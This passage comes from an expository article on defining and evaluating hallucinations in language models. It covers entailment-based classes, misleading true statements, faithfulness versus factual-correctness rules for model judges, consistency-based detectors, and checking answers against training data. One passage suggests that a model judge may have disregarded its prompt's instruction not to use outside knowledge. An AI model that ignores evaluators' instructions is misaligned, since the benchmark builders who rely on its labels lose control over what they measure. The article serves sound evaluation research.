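The category is broader than the example suggests. If E alone entails a sentence, then E and D together also entail it. Annotators could search the web, so any well-documented truth qualifies, even if it is unrelated to the document. "Paris is the capital of France" would get the same label as the inference about the Masters. The definitions are also asymmetric, because outside knowledge can support a sentence but cannot make it contradictory. If the source lists type 1 diabetes, "the patient does not need insulin" contradicts it only given medical knowledge. Ding and colleagues'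 definitions would therefore class the sentence as fabricated, as they would an invented detail about the patient's hobbies.

The hotel study had a similar problem. To check whether annotators were paying attention, Schmidtová and colleagues paired the description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about its views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Although 76% of annotators marked an error, only 39% chose the expected label, "incorrect", which meant that the highlight contradicted the description. Some of the others may have been careless, but the two texts contradict each other only if one adds the premise that the Hudson is not near Dubai. Without that premise, the description does not mention the view, and the right label is "non-checkable".

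Other premises are only usually true. Thomson and Reiter's inference that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis fails for a few games, such as the NBA Global Games. Strict entailment rejects this inference just as it rejects a wild guess, since the input guarantees neither. An evaluator could instead accept any addition whose probability, given the input, is above some threshold, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of additions. If a text contains ten independent additions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

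Van Deemter encountered this problem in a pilot study in which domain experts applied the logical classes to commercial advertisements. Some of the generated advertisements contained information that was missing from the input but could be inferred with high probability, and van Deemter leaves open whether this counts as hallucination. Others contained gratuitous praise, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The researchers encouraged annotators to overlook such claims because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to prove them false in court. Schmidtová and colleagues likewise did not count "a local gem" as an error in a hotel highlight.

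The court test accepts any claim that is hard to disprove, even if it lacks the support that the entailment test requires. This may be reasonable for an advertisement but would be reckless for a medical record. Van Deemter recognises that the court test checks whether the output is true, or likely to be true, rather than whether it follows from the input. Van Deemter's 2024 article describes the pilot as still in progress, and no results appear to have been published since.

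Doctors also disagree about probable inferences. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five clinicians checked notes against recordings of 57 mock consultations. In one note, written by the doctor who had conducted the consultation, the evaluators marked several medical conditions as incorrect because the patient had not mentioned them. A senior clinician found no fault with the note and concluded that the doctor had inferred the conditions. Moramarco and colleagues say it is therefore unclear whether the task has a single correct answer.

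Language models used as judges also do worst at detecting plausible additions. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with human annotation on texts generated from 110 small sets of facts. All the contradictions and corrupted names were in ten outputs from T5-large, an older model trained for the task. One judge detected all ten and the other detected eight. The more recent Nemotron-3-Ultra made no such errors, but nine of its outputs contained plausible details that the facts did not support, as did three from T5-large. The judges flagged only one of these twelve.

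The numbers are small, and the researcher who settled disputed cases could see the judges' explanations. But the result suggests that model judges can make recent systems look more faithful than they are, because the judges miss the main kind of error those systems still make.

### True but misleading statements

In the basketball report from the previous section, the sentence about Isaiah Thomas is literally true but seems to put him on the wrong team. Let L be the literal statement that Thomas scored 15 points and r the implied statement that he scored them for the Grizzlies. If the input includes the players' teams, it entails L but contradicts r, and therefore contradicts L ∧ r. An evaluator who includes the implication then finds a contradiction (class 3b), while a literal evaluator finds no error.

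Moramarco and colleagues found similar cases in medical notes. One generated note described a patient as "not working". The patient had been off sick for a few days, but the note made it sound as if they were unemployed.

Reiter proposes that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition includes the sentence about Thomas but not "wall-to-wall sunshine", because readers don't take that phrase literally. It would also include some half-truths.

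The drawback is that the label then depends on the reader. A fan who knows that Thomas played for the Phoenix Suns will not be misled. Someone who wrongly believes that every Italian restaurant serves pizza could be misled by "x is an Italian restaurant", even though the sentence is faithful. Reiter explains the Thomas example by what "most readers" would assume, so perhaps only typical readers should count. But Ding and colleagues object to relying on a generic hearer of this kind. Evaluators could instead report the percentage of readers who were misled, as the hotel study did with perceived errors, but they would need many readers for every text.

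Annotators agree less about misleading statements. In Thomson and Reiter's study, all three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 incorrect numbers but on only 7 of the 19 context errors. For nine of the other 12, one annotator had not marked any error. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases across all categories and thought the annotator had usually just missed the error. All three annotators also watched or played basketball regularly, so they sometimes had to imagine what a less knowledgeable reader would think.

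### Severity and the yes-or-no label

Reiter objects more broadly that most research treats hallucination as yes-or-no, although errors differ in severity and some cases, such as "close", are borderline. Moramarco and colleagues asked clinicians to mark an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. One error in their data resembles Reiter's example about the patient's wife: the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when only one child had vomited. The senior clinician judged this error non-critical.

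In tourism, the equivalent is business impact. Schmidtová and colleagues rated 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors:

| Business impact | Expected consequence | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | the passage contains no actual error | 32 |
| Low | customers are unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium | customers might complain, without asking for compensation | 13 |
| High | customers would probably want compensation, or the company's reputation would be at risk | 2 |

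Severity ratings add useful information, but they still require a yes-or-no decision. Someone had to decide that 32 of these passages contained no error before rating the rest. Borderline cases are a better argument against a yes-or-no label, because the evidence may not favour either answer.

### The case for a literal criterion

The main advantage of a literal criterion is consistent judgements. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts judged 300 short texts generated from sets of facts. They answered yes-or-no questions, including whether a text contained facts the data did not support and whether it left anything out. Their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the medical notes, agreement on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements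 and 0.37 for omissions. Moramarco and colleagues cite 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the criterion. The medical notes were longer, and the clinicians had to count errors. The 0.83 also includes questions about grammar and repetition. One of the three systems unmistakably invented facts in 40% of its texts, which probably made agreement easier. Better comparisons are hard to find, partly because 27 of the 64 human evaluations in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey of hallucination research did not report agreement.

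Evaluators can keep most of the consistency by checking literal support first and recording misleading statements separately, much as Thomson and Reiter do with context errors. But even the literal check requires some judgement. When the data linked a person to a team by the relation "club" and the text used "plays for", the judges in Priyanka and colleagues' study sometimes flagged the wording as unsupported. They were strictly right, since a club can have members who don't play, but many readers would consider it an ordinary paraphrase.

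## Which distinctions survive when the task supplies no source

Vague words and implied meanings are hard to evaluate even with the complete input. Many tasks require the output to express only part of the input, and some have no input to express. How much of the entailment analysis still applies depends on the task.

### From restaurant data to essays

Van Deemter considers the classification "applicable in full if and only if" the task is to express all the information in the input. The restaurant descriptions meet this condition, and so does using a language model to put a table into sentences. Using the model requires first converting the table into a line of marked-up text, a step van Deemter regards as almost trivial.

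Machine translation nearly fits the data-to-text definition. A translation should have exactly the same content as the original, so each should entail the other. Complications arise because the input is a text instead of data. "Where is the station?" is neither true nor false, so it can't entail anything, yet a translator has to express all of it. A text can also contradict itself, and a good translation has to preserve the contradiction. Since a contradiction entails everything, even an unrelated translation of such a text would pass the check for hallucinations.

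In summarisation and image captioning, the input should still entail the output, because a summary should not add anything to the article. But if the output also had to entail the input, a summary would have to contain everything in the article. Van Deemter concludes that this second requirement needs a substantial change, since a summary only has to include the most important content.

Without that change, several of the classes become useless. Any normal summary omits something, so it can neither match its article (class 0) nor be too strong for it (class 2a). A summary that adds nothing is too weak, whether it leaves out a minor detail or the main event. A summary that adds something belongs in class 3a if the article merely fails to support the addition, and in 3b if the article contradicts it. Apart from tautologies and self-contradictions, the split between 3a and 3b is the same as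 Ji and colleagues' distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations. Answers to questions about a supplied document work in much the same way, because they should follow from the document but convey only what the question asks for.

Unrestricted question answering and essay writing supply no source. The prompt can't serve as the premise, since a question or an instruction is neither true nor false. One could treat the training data as the input, but van Deemter warns that it would tend to contain contradictions.

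| Task | Should the input entail the output? | Should the output entail the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text generation that must express everything | yes | yes |
| Translation | yes | yes |
| Summarisation and captioning | yes | only the most important content |
| Unrestricted question answering and essays | no obvious input | no obvious input |

For the last row, van Deemter suggests asking whether the output is true and perhaps whether it is informative enough.

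The "if and only if" condition limits where the whole classification applies, but some of its parts can still apply elsewhere, as they do in summarisation. One has to find out which parts apply to open-ended text.

### Conflict with the prompt, the text and the world

One popular approach is to sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, distinguish three types:

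- *Input-conflicting* content deviates from what the user provided. A user asks for a summary of a paragraph about "my friend Hill", and the summary calls the friend Lucas.
- *Context-conflicting* content conflicts with what the model wrote earlier. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and his concern for players' health. It then claims that "Stern's words and actions" clash with that concern.
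- *Fact-conflicting* content conflicts with established knowledge of the world. A model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, when the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

These three types differ in what the output is compared with and leave the logical relation rather loose, whereas Van Deemter's classes distinguish several logical relations to a single input. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B some paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple Jobs's mentor had returned to in Japan. The model answered "Eihei-ji", which did not appear in the paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it would be extrinsic unless the paragraphs ruled that temple out.

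Even the summary about Lucas contradicts the paragraph only if both describe the same friend, and the user could have two friends who like basketball. Most readers would assume it is the same friend without noticing, just as they would assume that an Italian restaurant is not also Norwegian.

The fact-conflicting category is broad too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the survey defines it as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". The survey's 2025 version expands the category to include all content that nobody can verify. Zhang and colleagues say they want a clear standard, and acknowledge that some researchers would not count unverifiable statements as hallucinations.

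A model that translates a text when asked to summarize it has disobeyed the instruction but not contradicted it, because the instruction made no claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the instruction in a prompt from the material it applies to. Only a conflict with the material resembles the older idea of hallucination.

One could combine the two approaches by asking, for each comparison, whether the output contradicts the reference source or merely lacks support from it. A contradiction indicates that something is wrong whatever the source was meant to contain, but missing support indicates a fault only if the source should contain everything the output may say. Restaurant data meet that condition when the system has to express them and nothing else. The earlier sentences of an essay do not, because each new sentence should normally add something they do not entail. A question does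 not meet it either, because it should not entail its own answer.

### Checks that need no source

Two of van Deemter's classes, tautologies (⊨ O) and self-contradictions (⊨ ¬O), depend on the output alone, so an evaluator can still check for them in an essay or an answer written without a source text.

Checking for contradictions is probably more useful than checking for tautologies, since few answers are tautologies. From clinicians' comments on generated medical notes, Moramarco and colleagues counted 25 contradictions, 17 hallucinations and 34 incorrect statements. One note reported "no family history of bowel issues" but also said that the patient's father had a history of colon cancer. Reiter points out that one of these statements must be false, even if nobody knows which.

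The evaluator needs no record of the consultation to see this, but does need some background knowledge. Let N be the statement that no relative has had a bowel problem, and C the statement that the father had colon cancer. N and C are consistent until one adds a premise K, that a father is a relative and colon cancer is a bowel problem. With K, they can't both be true:

K ∧ C ⊨ ¬N

Both could still be false. Perhaps the father was healthy and an aunt had Crohn's disease. To correct the note, someone would have to go back to the recording or ask the patient.

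A note that contradicts itself may still be faithful to the conversation. Moramarco and colleagues think the contradictions arose partly because their models followed the order of the conversation. A patient might deny any family history, then remember their father's illness ten minutes later. A note that recorded both remarks would be faithful to each and still contradict itself. In four other comments, the clinicians reported that a patient had corrected herself and the note had missed the correction.

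Researchers also disagree about whether to count contradictions as hallucinations. Reiter says Moramarco and colleagues regard them as hallucinations, but their taxonomy lists contradictions as a discourse problem, separate from factual errors such as hallucinations.

Passing both checks is little evidence that a text is true. "Between 35 and 40 degrees" passes because it is neither self-contradictory nor tautologous, but it is false on a day when the temperature is 25. The answer about Afonso II also passes, as does each of the three dissertation titles that Kalai and colleagues obtained from different models. Comparing the titles would have shown that at most one could be correct, but not that all three were wrong.

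### Answers that are consistently wrong

One could extend the check by asking a model the same question several times. If the question has only one correct answer and the model's answers differ in meaning, at least one of them must be wrong. Many hallucination detectors rely on this idea or on related measures of a model's uncertainty.

The method misses errors that a model repeats. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the wording or order of prompts without changing the questions. One medical question was about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the multiple-choice options, Llama3-8B selected different drugs, but Llama3-8B-Instruct selected tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy.

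Ganesh and colleagues measured a model's self-consistency on a question as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer, and counted an answer as stable if that probability was at least 0.8. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most errors were stable, presumably because models that have learned a popular myth from their training text repeat it however the question is phrased. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, far more of the errors changed with the prompt. One Llama 2 model gave different answers to about 60% of the questions depending on the prompt, although its overall accuracy stayed close to 35%.

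They also tested four detection methods that use no outside knowledge. For each of 16 models, they averaged each method's scores over correct answers and over incorrect ones, and tested whether the two averages differed systematically. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the methods separated correct from incorrect answers at the 5% significance level, but all four separated stable from unstable ones.

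Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. This seems too strong for the other two benchmarks in the comparison, where three of the four methods did separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Unstable answers are often wrong, so instability is some evidence of error, though stability is poor evidence of truth, particularly on questions many people get wrong.

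The models in that study are old and the questions were multiple-choice, but there is evidence that larger models do not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary between repeated answers become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats stay as frequent or become more frequent. All four types of detection method tested struggled with the repeated errors. Different models often repeated different errors, so using a second model as a verifier improved detection. The second model serves as another source of information, although it can also be wrong.

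### Applying a source-based rule to open-domain answers

Evaluating truth therefore requires something outside the text. Question-answering datasets seem to provide it, because each question comes with a short reference answer. Researchers who test hallucination detectors often have a model answer the questions, then label each answer automatically by comparing it with the reference. The reference takes the place of the source that open-ended generation lacks, which makes it tempting to apply the data-to-text rule unchanged.

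Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested what happens when evaluators do so. Let R be the reference answer, a the model's answer and c any claim in it. The faithfulness rule labels the answer a hallucination if the reference fails to support at least one claim:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if, for some c in a, R ⊭ c

The factual-correctness rule requires a contradiction or a false detail:

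y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for some c in a, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific, verifiable and false

A faithfulness rule classes an answer as a hallucination if any part of it is unsupported by the reference, while a factuality rule does so only if some part is false. Suppose the question is what the capital of France is, and the reference is "Paris". Under both rules, "Paris" is acceptable and "Lyon" is a hallucination. "Paris, founded in 1887" is also a hallucination under both, because the date is unsupported and false. The rules differ on a correct answer with a true addition, such as "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The reference doesn't mention the river, so this is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

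This disagreement follows from the definitions. To learn how often it occurs in practice, Valjakka and colleagues asked three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) the same 300 questions and collected 900 answers. About a third of the questions came from each of TriviaQA, which asks for simple facts, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA.

One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting Wikipedia and other public sources when the reference was not enough to check a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90% of these, with a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.81. The first person labelled 401 of the 900 answers as containing a hallucination.

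Valjakka and colleagues compared these labels with automatic ones. They gave an NLI model the reference as its premise and the answer as its hypothesis, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. They also had language models judge the answers under each rule. The table gives the range of κ across the three sets of answers, and the share of the 499 correct answers that each method wrongly flagged.

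| Method | κ, faithfulness rule | κ, factual-correctness rule | Correct answers flagged, faithfulness rule | Correct answers flagged, factual-correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.03–0.05 | not applicable | 94% | not applicable |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 51% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 17% | 11% |

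The NLI model's agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance. It flagged 863 of the 900 answers, and over 98% of its errors were false alarms. The flagged answers were only slightly more likely to contain a hallucination than answers overall (46% versus 45%).

GPT-5.4 had similar trouble under the faithfulness rule and did much better under the factual-correctness rule, but it also missed more hallucinations. Under the faithfulness rule it missed only four of the 401, because it flagged nearly everything. Under the factual-correctness rule it missed 47. Someone who wanted to catch every possible error, and had time to review many false alarms, might still prefer the stricter faithfulness rule.

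Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed little. The faithfulness prompt told judges to count any unsupported claim and not to use external knowledge. Claude may have disregarded the second instruction or read "supported" generously, and the study doesn't establish which. Its higher agreement is therefore not evidence that it followed the prompt better than GPT-5.4, and may be evidence that it followed it worse. This is a problem for benchmark builders, because two capable judges can produce very different labels from the same written rule.

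Weaker judges did not always benefit from the factual-correctness rule. Llama-3-8B missed 260 hallucinations under this rule, compared with 108 under the faithfulness rule. It had passed a simple test with one case for each of the six branches of the instructions, so it could apply the rule to easy examples. Perhaps it lacked the knowledge to recognise false details in real answers.

### What caused the false alarms

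The factual-correctness prompt was longer and included a decision tree, so its format alone might have helped the judges. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and gave all four prompts to GPT-5-mini. The rule affected agreement with the human labels far more than the format did. Agreement was 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.71 and 0.74 for the two factual-correctness prompts.

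The two rules also differ in their use of outside knowledge. The faithfulness prompts forbid it, while the factual-correctness prompts depend on it, because a judge cannot otherwise tell whether an added date is true. An intermediate rule would flag only contradictions of the reference, so the judge would need no other facts about the subject. This rule should avoid most of the false alarms, but it would accept false additions such as "Paris, founded in 1887". Valjakka and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from distinguishing contradiction from absence and how much from letting the judge use its own knowledge.

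One experiment directly tested whether additions caused the false alarms. It started with 140 answers that both annotators had labelled correct. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each answer to its core without adding or rewriting any words. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. One full answer correctly names *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then adds its publication year and a plot description. Deleting these additions removed the false alarm.

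Additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in this test, but almost a quarter of the short, correct answers still failed. A judge that applied the faithfulness rule properly should have accepted most of them.

The NLI model was also at a disadvantage because its premise was only the reference. For a question about who led the Israelites after the death of Moses, the reference is "Joshua". A name is not a statement, so it can't entail even "Joshua led the Israelites after the death of Moses", which only combines the question with the correct answer. A language model acting as a judge can read "Joshua" as shorthand for the full sentence, but an NLI model only checks whether one text entails the other.

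Dušek and Kasner avoided this problem by turning each data item into a sentence before running their NLI model. One could do the same here by combining the question and the reference. Valjakka and colleagues did not, so their κ of 0.03 to 0.05 reflects both the rule and an unsuitable premise. They limit their conclusions to the NLI model they used.

Bare phrases can't be the whole explanation, however. References in TruthfulQA are generally full sentences, such as "The Taliban was behind the murder attempt on Malala Yousafzai". The study gives no separate NLI results for that dataset, but it does for the 258 answers that were cut off at the length limit, 192 of which were to TruthfulQA questions. The NLI model's κ was 0.05 on the cut-off answers and 0.03 on complete ones, so it did about equally badly where most references were full sentences. The cut-off answers were also the longest and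 had the most room for additions. It seems likely that either a bare reference or a long addition was enough to make the test fail.

The threshold of 0.5 also contributed to the low agreement. When the researchers lowered it to 0.01, κ rose to between 0.22 and 0.40. The model's probabilities evidently contained some information about correctness, although nearly all were below 0.5 and so didn't count as entailment. The higher κ values are optimistic because the researchers chose the new threshold using the same answers on which they measured agreement.

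Similar problems may affect published tests of hallucination detectors. In several of the studies that Valjakka and colleagues review, an answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference reaches 0.3 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 900 answers, the thresholds that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 might suit answers of a few words, but a correct answer of 50 words can hardly reach it when the reference is a single name.

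The exact figures may not generalize well because the generators were small. They hallucinated in 38% to 51% of their answers, and a length limit cut off 29% of the answers. Stronger models should make fewer false additions and more true ones, which would make the faithfulness rule less useful as a test of truth. If a better model hallucinated in 5% of its answers and the NLI model flagged correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, only about 5% of the flagged answers would contain hallucinations. By contrast, unsupported claims in the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied were likely to be false.

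Longer answers may also make the human labels less reliable. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. When an answer has a dozen details to check, either the annotator or a judge could easily miss one.

### Contradiction and missing support

The results support keeping van Deemter's distinction between classes 3a and 3b, but with different consequences for open-ended generation. An answer that contradicts a correct reference is wrong, just as a data-to-text output is wrong if it contradicts its data. In data-to-text generation, the evaluator could also report a hallucination when a claim goes beyond the data. When a claim in an open-domain answer goes beyond the reference, the reference doesn't settle whether the claim is true, so the evaluator has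 to find out.

Detecting the contradiction between "Lyon" and the reference answer "Paris" again requires an extra premise, which is that a country normally has one capital. The question implies this by asking for *the* capital, much as the equals sign in Food(x) = Italian limited the restaurant to one kind of food. If the question had asked for a large French city, both answers would be correct, and a judge that checked only for a mismatch with the reference would wrongly report an error.

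Some claims remain undecided even after a search. The answer about Salinger praises the novel's "candid portrayal of teenage angst". Valjakka and colleagues count an addition as a hallucination only if it contains a specific, verifiable detail that is false, so they would accept this one. Zhang and colleagues treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, so on a strict reading they would count it as a hallucination. Under their rule, unsupported content is again hallucinated, but the source is now everything people know about the world instead of a short reference answer. That source is much larger, but it still doesn't contain everything a good answer may say. Zhang and colleagues' own example is an idea for a research paper, which nobody can verify in advance. They count it as a hallucination, but add that hallucinations are not always harmful.

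## Choosing what an answer is checked against

To test an open-ended answer for entailment, an evaluator must choose a premise to replace the input, and this choice can change whether the answer passes. Some researchers check the answer against the model's training data, and others against facts about the world. An evaluator can also specify a reference source in advance or use the sources the model cites.

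### Training data as the reference source

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the model's training data or the user's input. Ji also led the survey whose definitions van Deemter used. The new definition is meant to separate hallucination from factuality, the paper's word for factual correctness. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which may be hard to find or controversial, whereas judging hallucination under this definition requires only the information the model had access to.

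They also argue that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but its knowledge stays the same. To make it more factual, developers have to add knowledge, for example by letting it retrieve documents.

Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Games in Paris a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. Bang and colleagues consider this answer factually wrong but not hallucinated, because it agrees with the training data. In their example of the reverse, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

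HalluLens keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. The earlier survey defined both kinds of hallucination against the same source. In HalluLens, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. Content that the input neither supports nor contradicts can now be intrinsic, so adding "veggie" to the description of the Italian restaurant would change from extrinsic to intrinsic. The labels now identify the reference source, but they no longer separate contradiction from missing support.

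For intrinsic hallucinations, Bang and colleagues recommend existing benchmarks. For extrinsic ones they created three tasks:

- *PreciseWikiQA* has 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951.
- *LongWiki* has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages.
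- *NonExistentRefusal* asks about things that do not exist. Some of the names recombine parts of real names of species or medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models invented the others, including a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. A model passes if it does not treat the thing as real.

Each evaluation uses new questions, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. In April 2025, Bang and colleagues reported results for 13 models, all now old. The table shows the results for four of these models.

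| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong when it answered | Claims supported in long answers | Recombined names accepted as real | Invented names accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 71% | 66% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 2% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 57% | 56% | 57% | 60% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 81% | 39% | 95% | 78% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on the short questions it answered, but it declined so many that it got only 32% of the full set right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than invented ones, perhaps because an unfamiliar Latin species name looks less suspicious than an unfamiliar shop name.

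On the short questions, Bang and colleagues count declining to answer as a fault, because the answers are presumably in the training data. But a model may not retain everything in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only on true statements would still make errors. They expect a base model (one without further training) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once. Declining could be the most sensible response to a question about such a fact.

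### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Most developers do not publish their training data, so the first two HalluLens tasks use Wikipedia instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the HalluLens definitions and describes Wikipedia as a proxy for what a model should know from training.

Wikipedia is an imperfect proxy for the training data because an answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may agree with a newspaper or forum post in that data. PreciseWikiQA would count such an answer as a hallucination, even though it isn't one by the HalluLens definition. LongWiki has the same problem with claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

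In practice, these tasks measure agreement with Wikipedia, as many tests of factual correctness do. Bang and colleagues found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models similarly to SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that draws about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Their distinction between hallucination and factuality therefore affects how we interpret the scores more than it affects the scores.

NonExistentRefusal depends less on Wikipedia, since there should be no true information about an invented bookstore anywhere. However, Agnimo and colleagues point out that it measures whether a model fails to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. In one response, a Claude model described a non-existent plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then said it could provide no other information with confidence. A yes-or-no score for accepting the name treats that response the same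 as a page of invented detail.

### Tracing answers to open training data

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a system that searches the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found documents with the same words, which users could open and read.

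A document can contain the same words as an answer without entailing it, for example if it quotes a claim in order to deny it. The OLMoTrace developers warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as supporting evidence. The system also merges overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that this merged passage may never occur in the training data. For example, "the Space Needle was built for" and "was built for the 1889 World's Fair" could be exact matches from different documents, but merging them produces a false statement.

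The training data may support an answer even when there is no long match, because a model can paraphrase, and even small changes of wording can break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming identifiers in code, such as variables, breaks it into short matches that many documents share. In longer snippets, OLMoTrace then no longer ranked the true source first.

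How often word sequences appear in the training data is also a weak sign of hallucination. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short sequences from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. For open-domain questions, the counts for the question distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better guide. On TriviaQA, adding the counts to that probability raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 77.3% to 78.1%.

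Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched for facts instead of counting words. They sort errors into three types:

- Type A: the training data contain the correct fact, but the model still gets it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contain the incorrect fact, or a statement that becomes incorrect out of context.
- Type C: the training data contain neither the correct nor the incorrect fact.

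When models gave the wrong universities for US senators, the correct ones were usually in the data (type A). Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the nonexistent Python packages it imported were named in the corpus that the researchers searched (type B). The samples were small, and only one of the eight models, OLMo, had public training data. For the others, the researchers searched open corpora that the models might have learned from.

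The HalluLens definition does not count an error as a hallucination if the training data support it. But the package names show how hard it is to establish support. Some of them occurred in documents as the name of a file in someone's own project, or of a function inside another package. Those documents are not evidence that anyone can download a package of that name, so they do not support the model's use of it.

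Researchers can avoid this difficulty by controlling the training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a model on facts about a known set of individuals, then tested it on individuals not in the data. The model was overconfident about the new people, though less confident than about the people it had seen. The researchers knew that the data could not support its answers about the new people, and nobody can know this about the answers of an ordinary commercial model.

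### When the training data contradict themselves

Even with a complete, searchable copy of the training data, it would be difficult to check answers against it, because parts of the data contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with other information there.

Some conflicts between statements disappear once the statements are dated. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the example of the British prime minister, who was Boris Johnson according to data from 2020 and Rishi Sunak according to data from 2022. "Johnson was prime minister in 2020" does not contradict "Sunak was prime minister in late 2022". But web pages often omit the date, and training typically ignores when or where a text appeared.

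Van Deemter notes that treating all this data as the input would require a non-classical logic. In classical logic, the contradictions in the data would entail every statement, as the veggie steak description did. For example, if the data contained both "the bridge opened in 1932" and its negation, they would entail that the Moon is made of cheese.

1. P is in the data.
2. P entails "P or Q", because at least one of the two is true.
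3. ¬P is also in the data. Together with "P or Q", it entails Q.

The same steps work for ¬Q, so one disagreement about a bridge makes the data both entail and contradict every possible output. The test for support then classifies no output as a hallucination, while the test for contradiction classifies every output as one.

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail everything. Some of these logics allow a statement to be both true and false, which makes the third step invalid. "P or Q" might hold only because P does, even though ¬P holds as well, so the conflicting reports about the bridge imply nothing about the Moon. But rejecting the third step means giving up a common and useful form of reasoning. If a hotel is in Leeds or York, and it is not in Leeds, it must be in York. Van Deemter warns that a paraconsistent logic would considerably complicate the idea of an output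 following from an input. Such a logic would not settle the date of the bridge either, because data that contain both P and ¬P would still entail both.

Bang and colleagues have a simpler rule. Content is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. In the notation of entailment:

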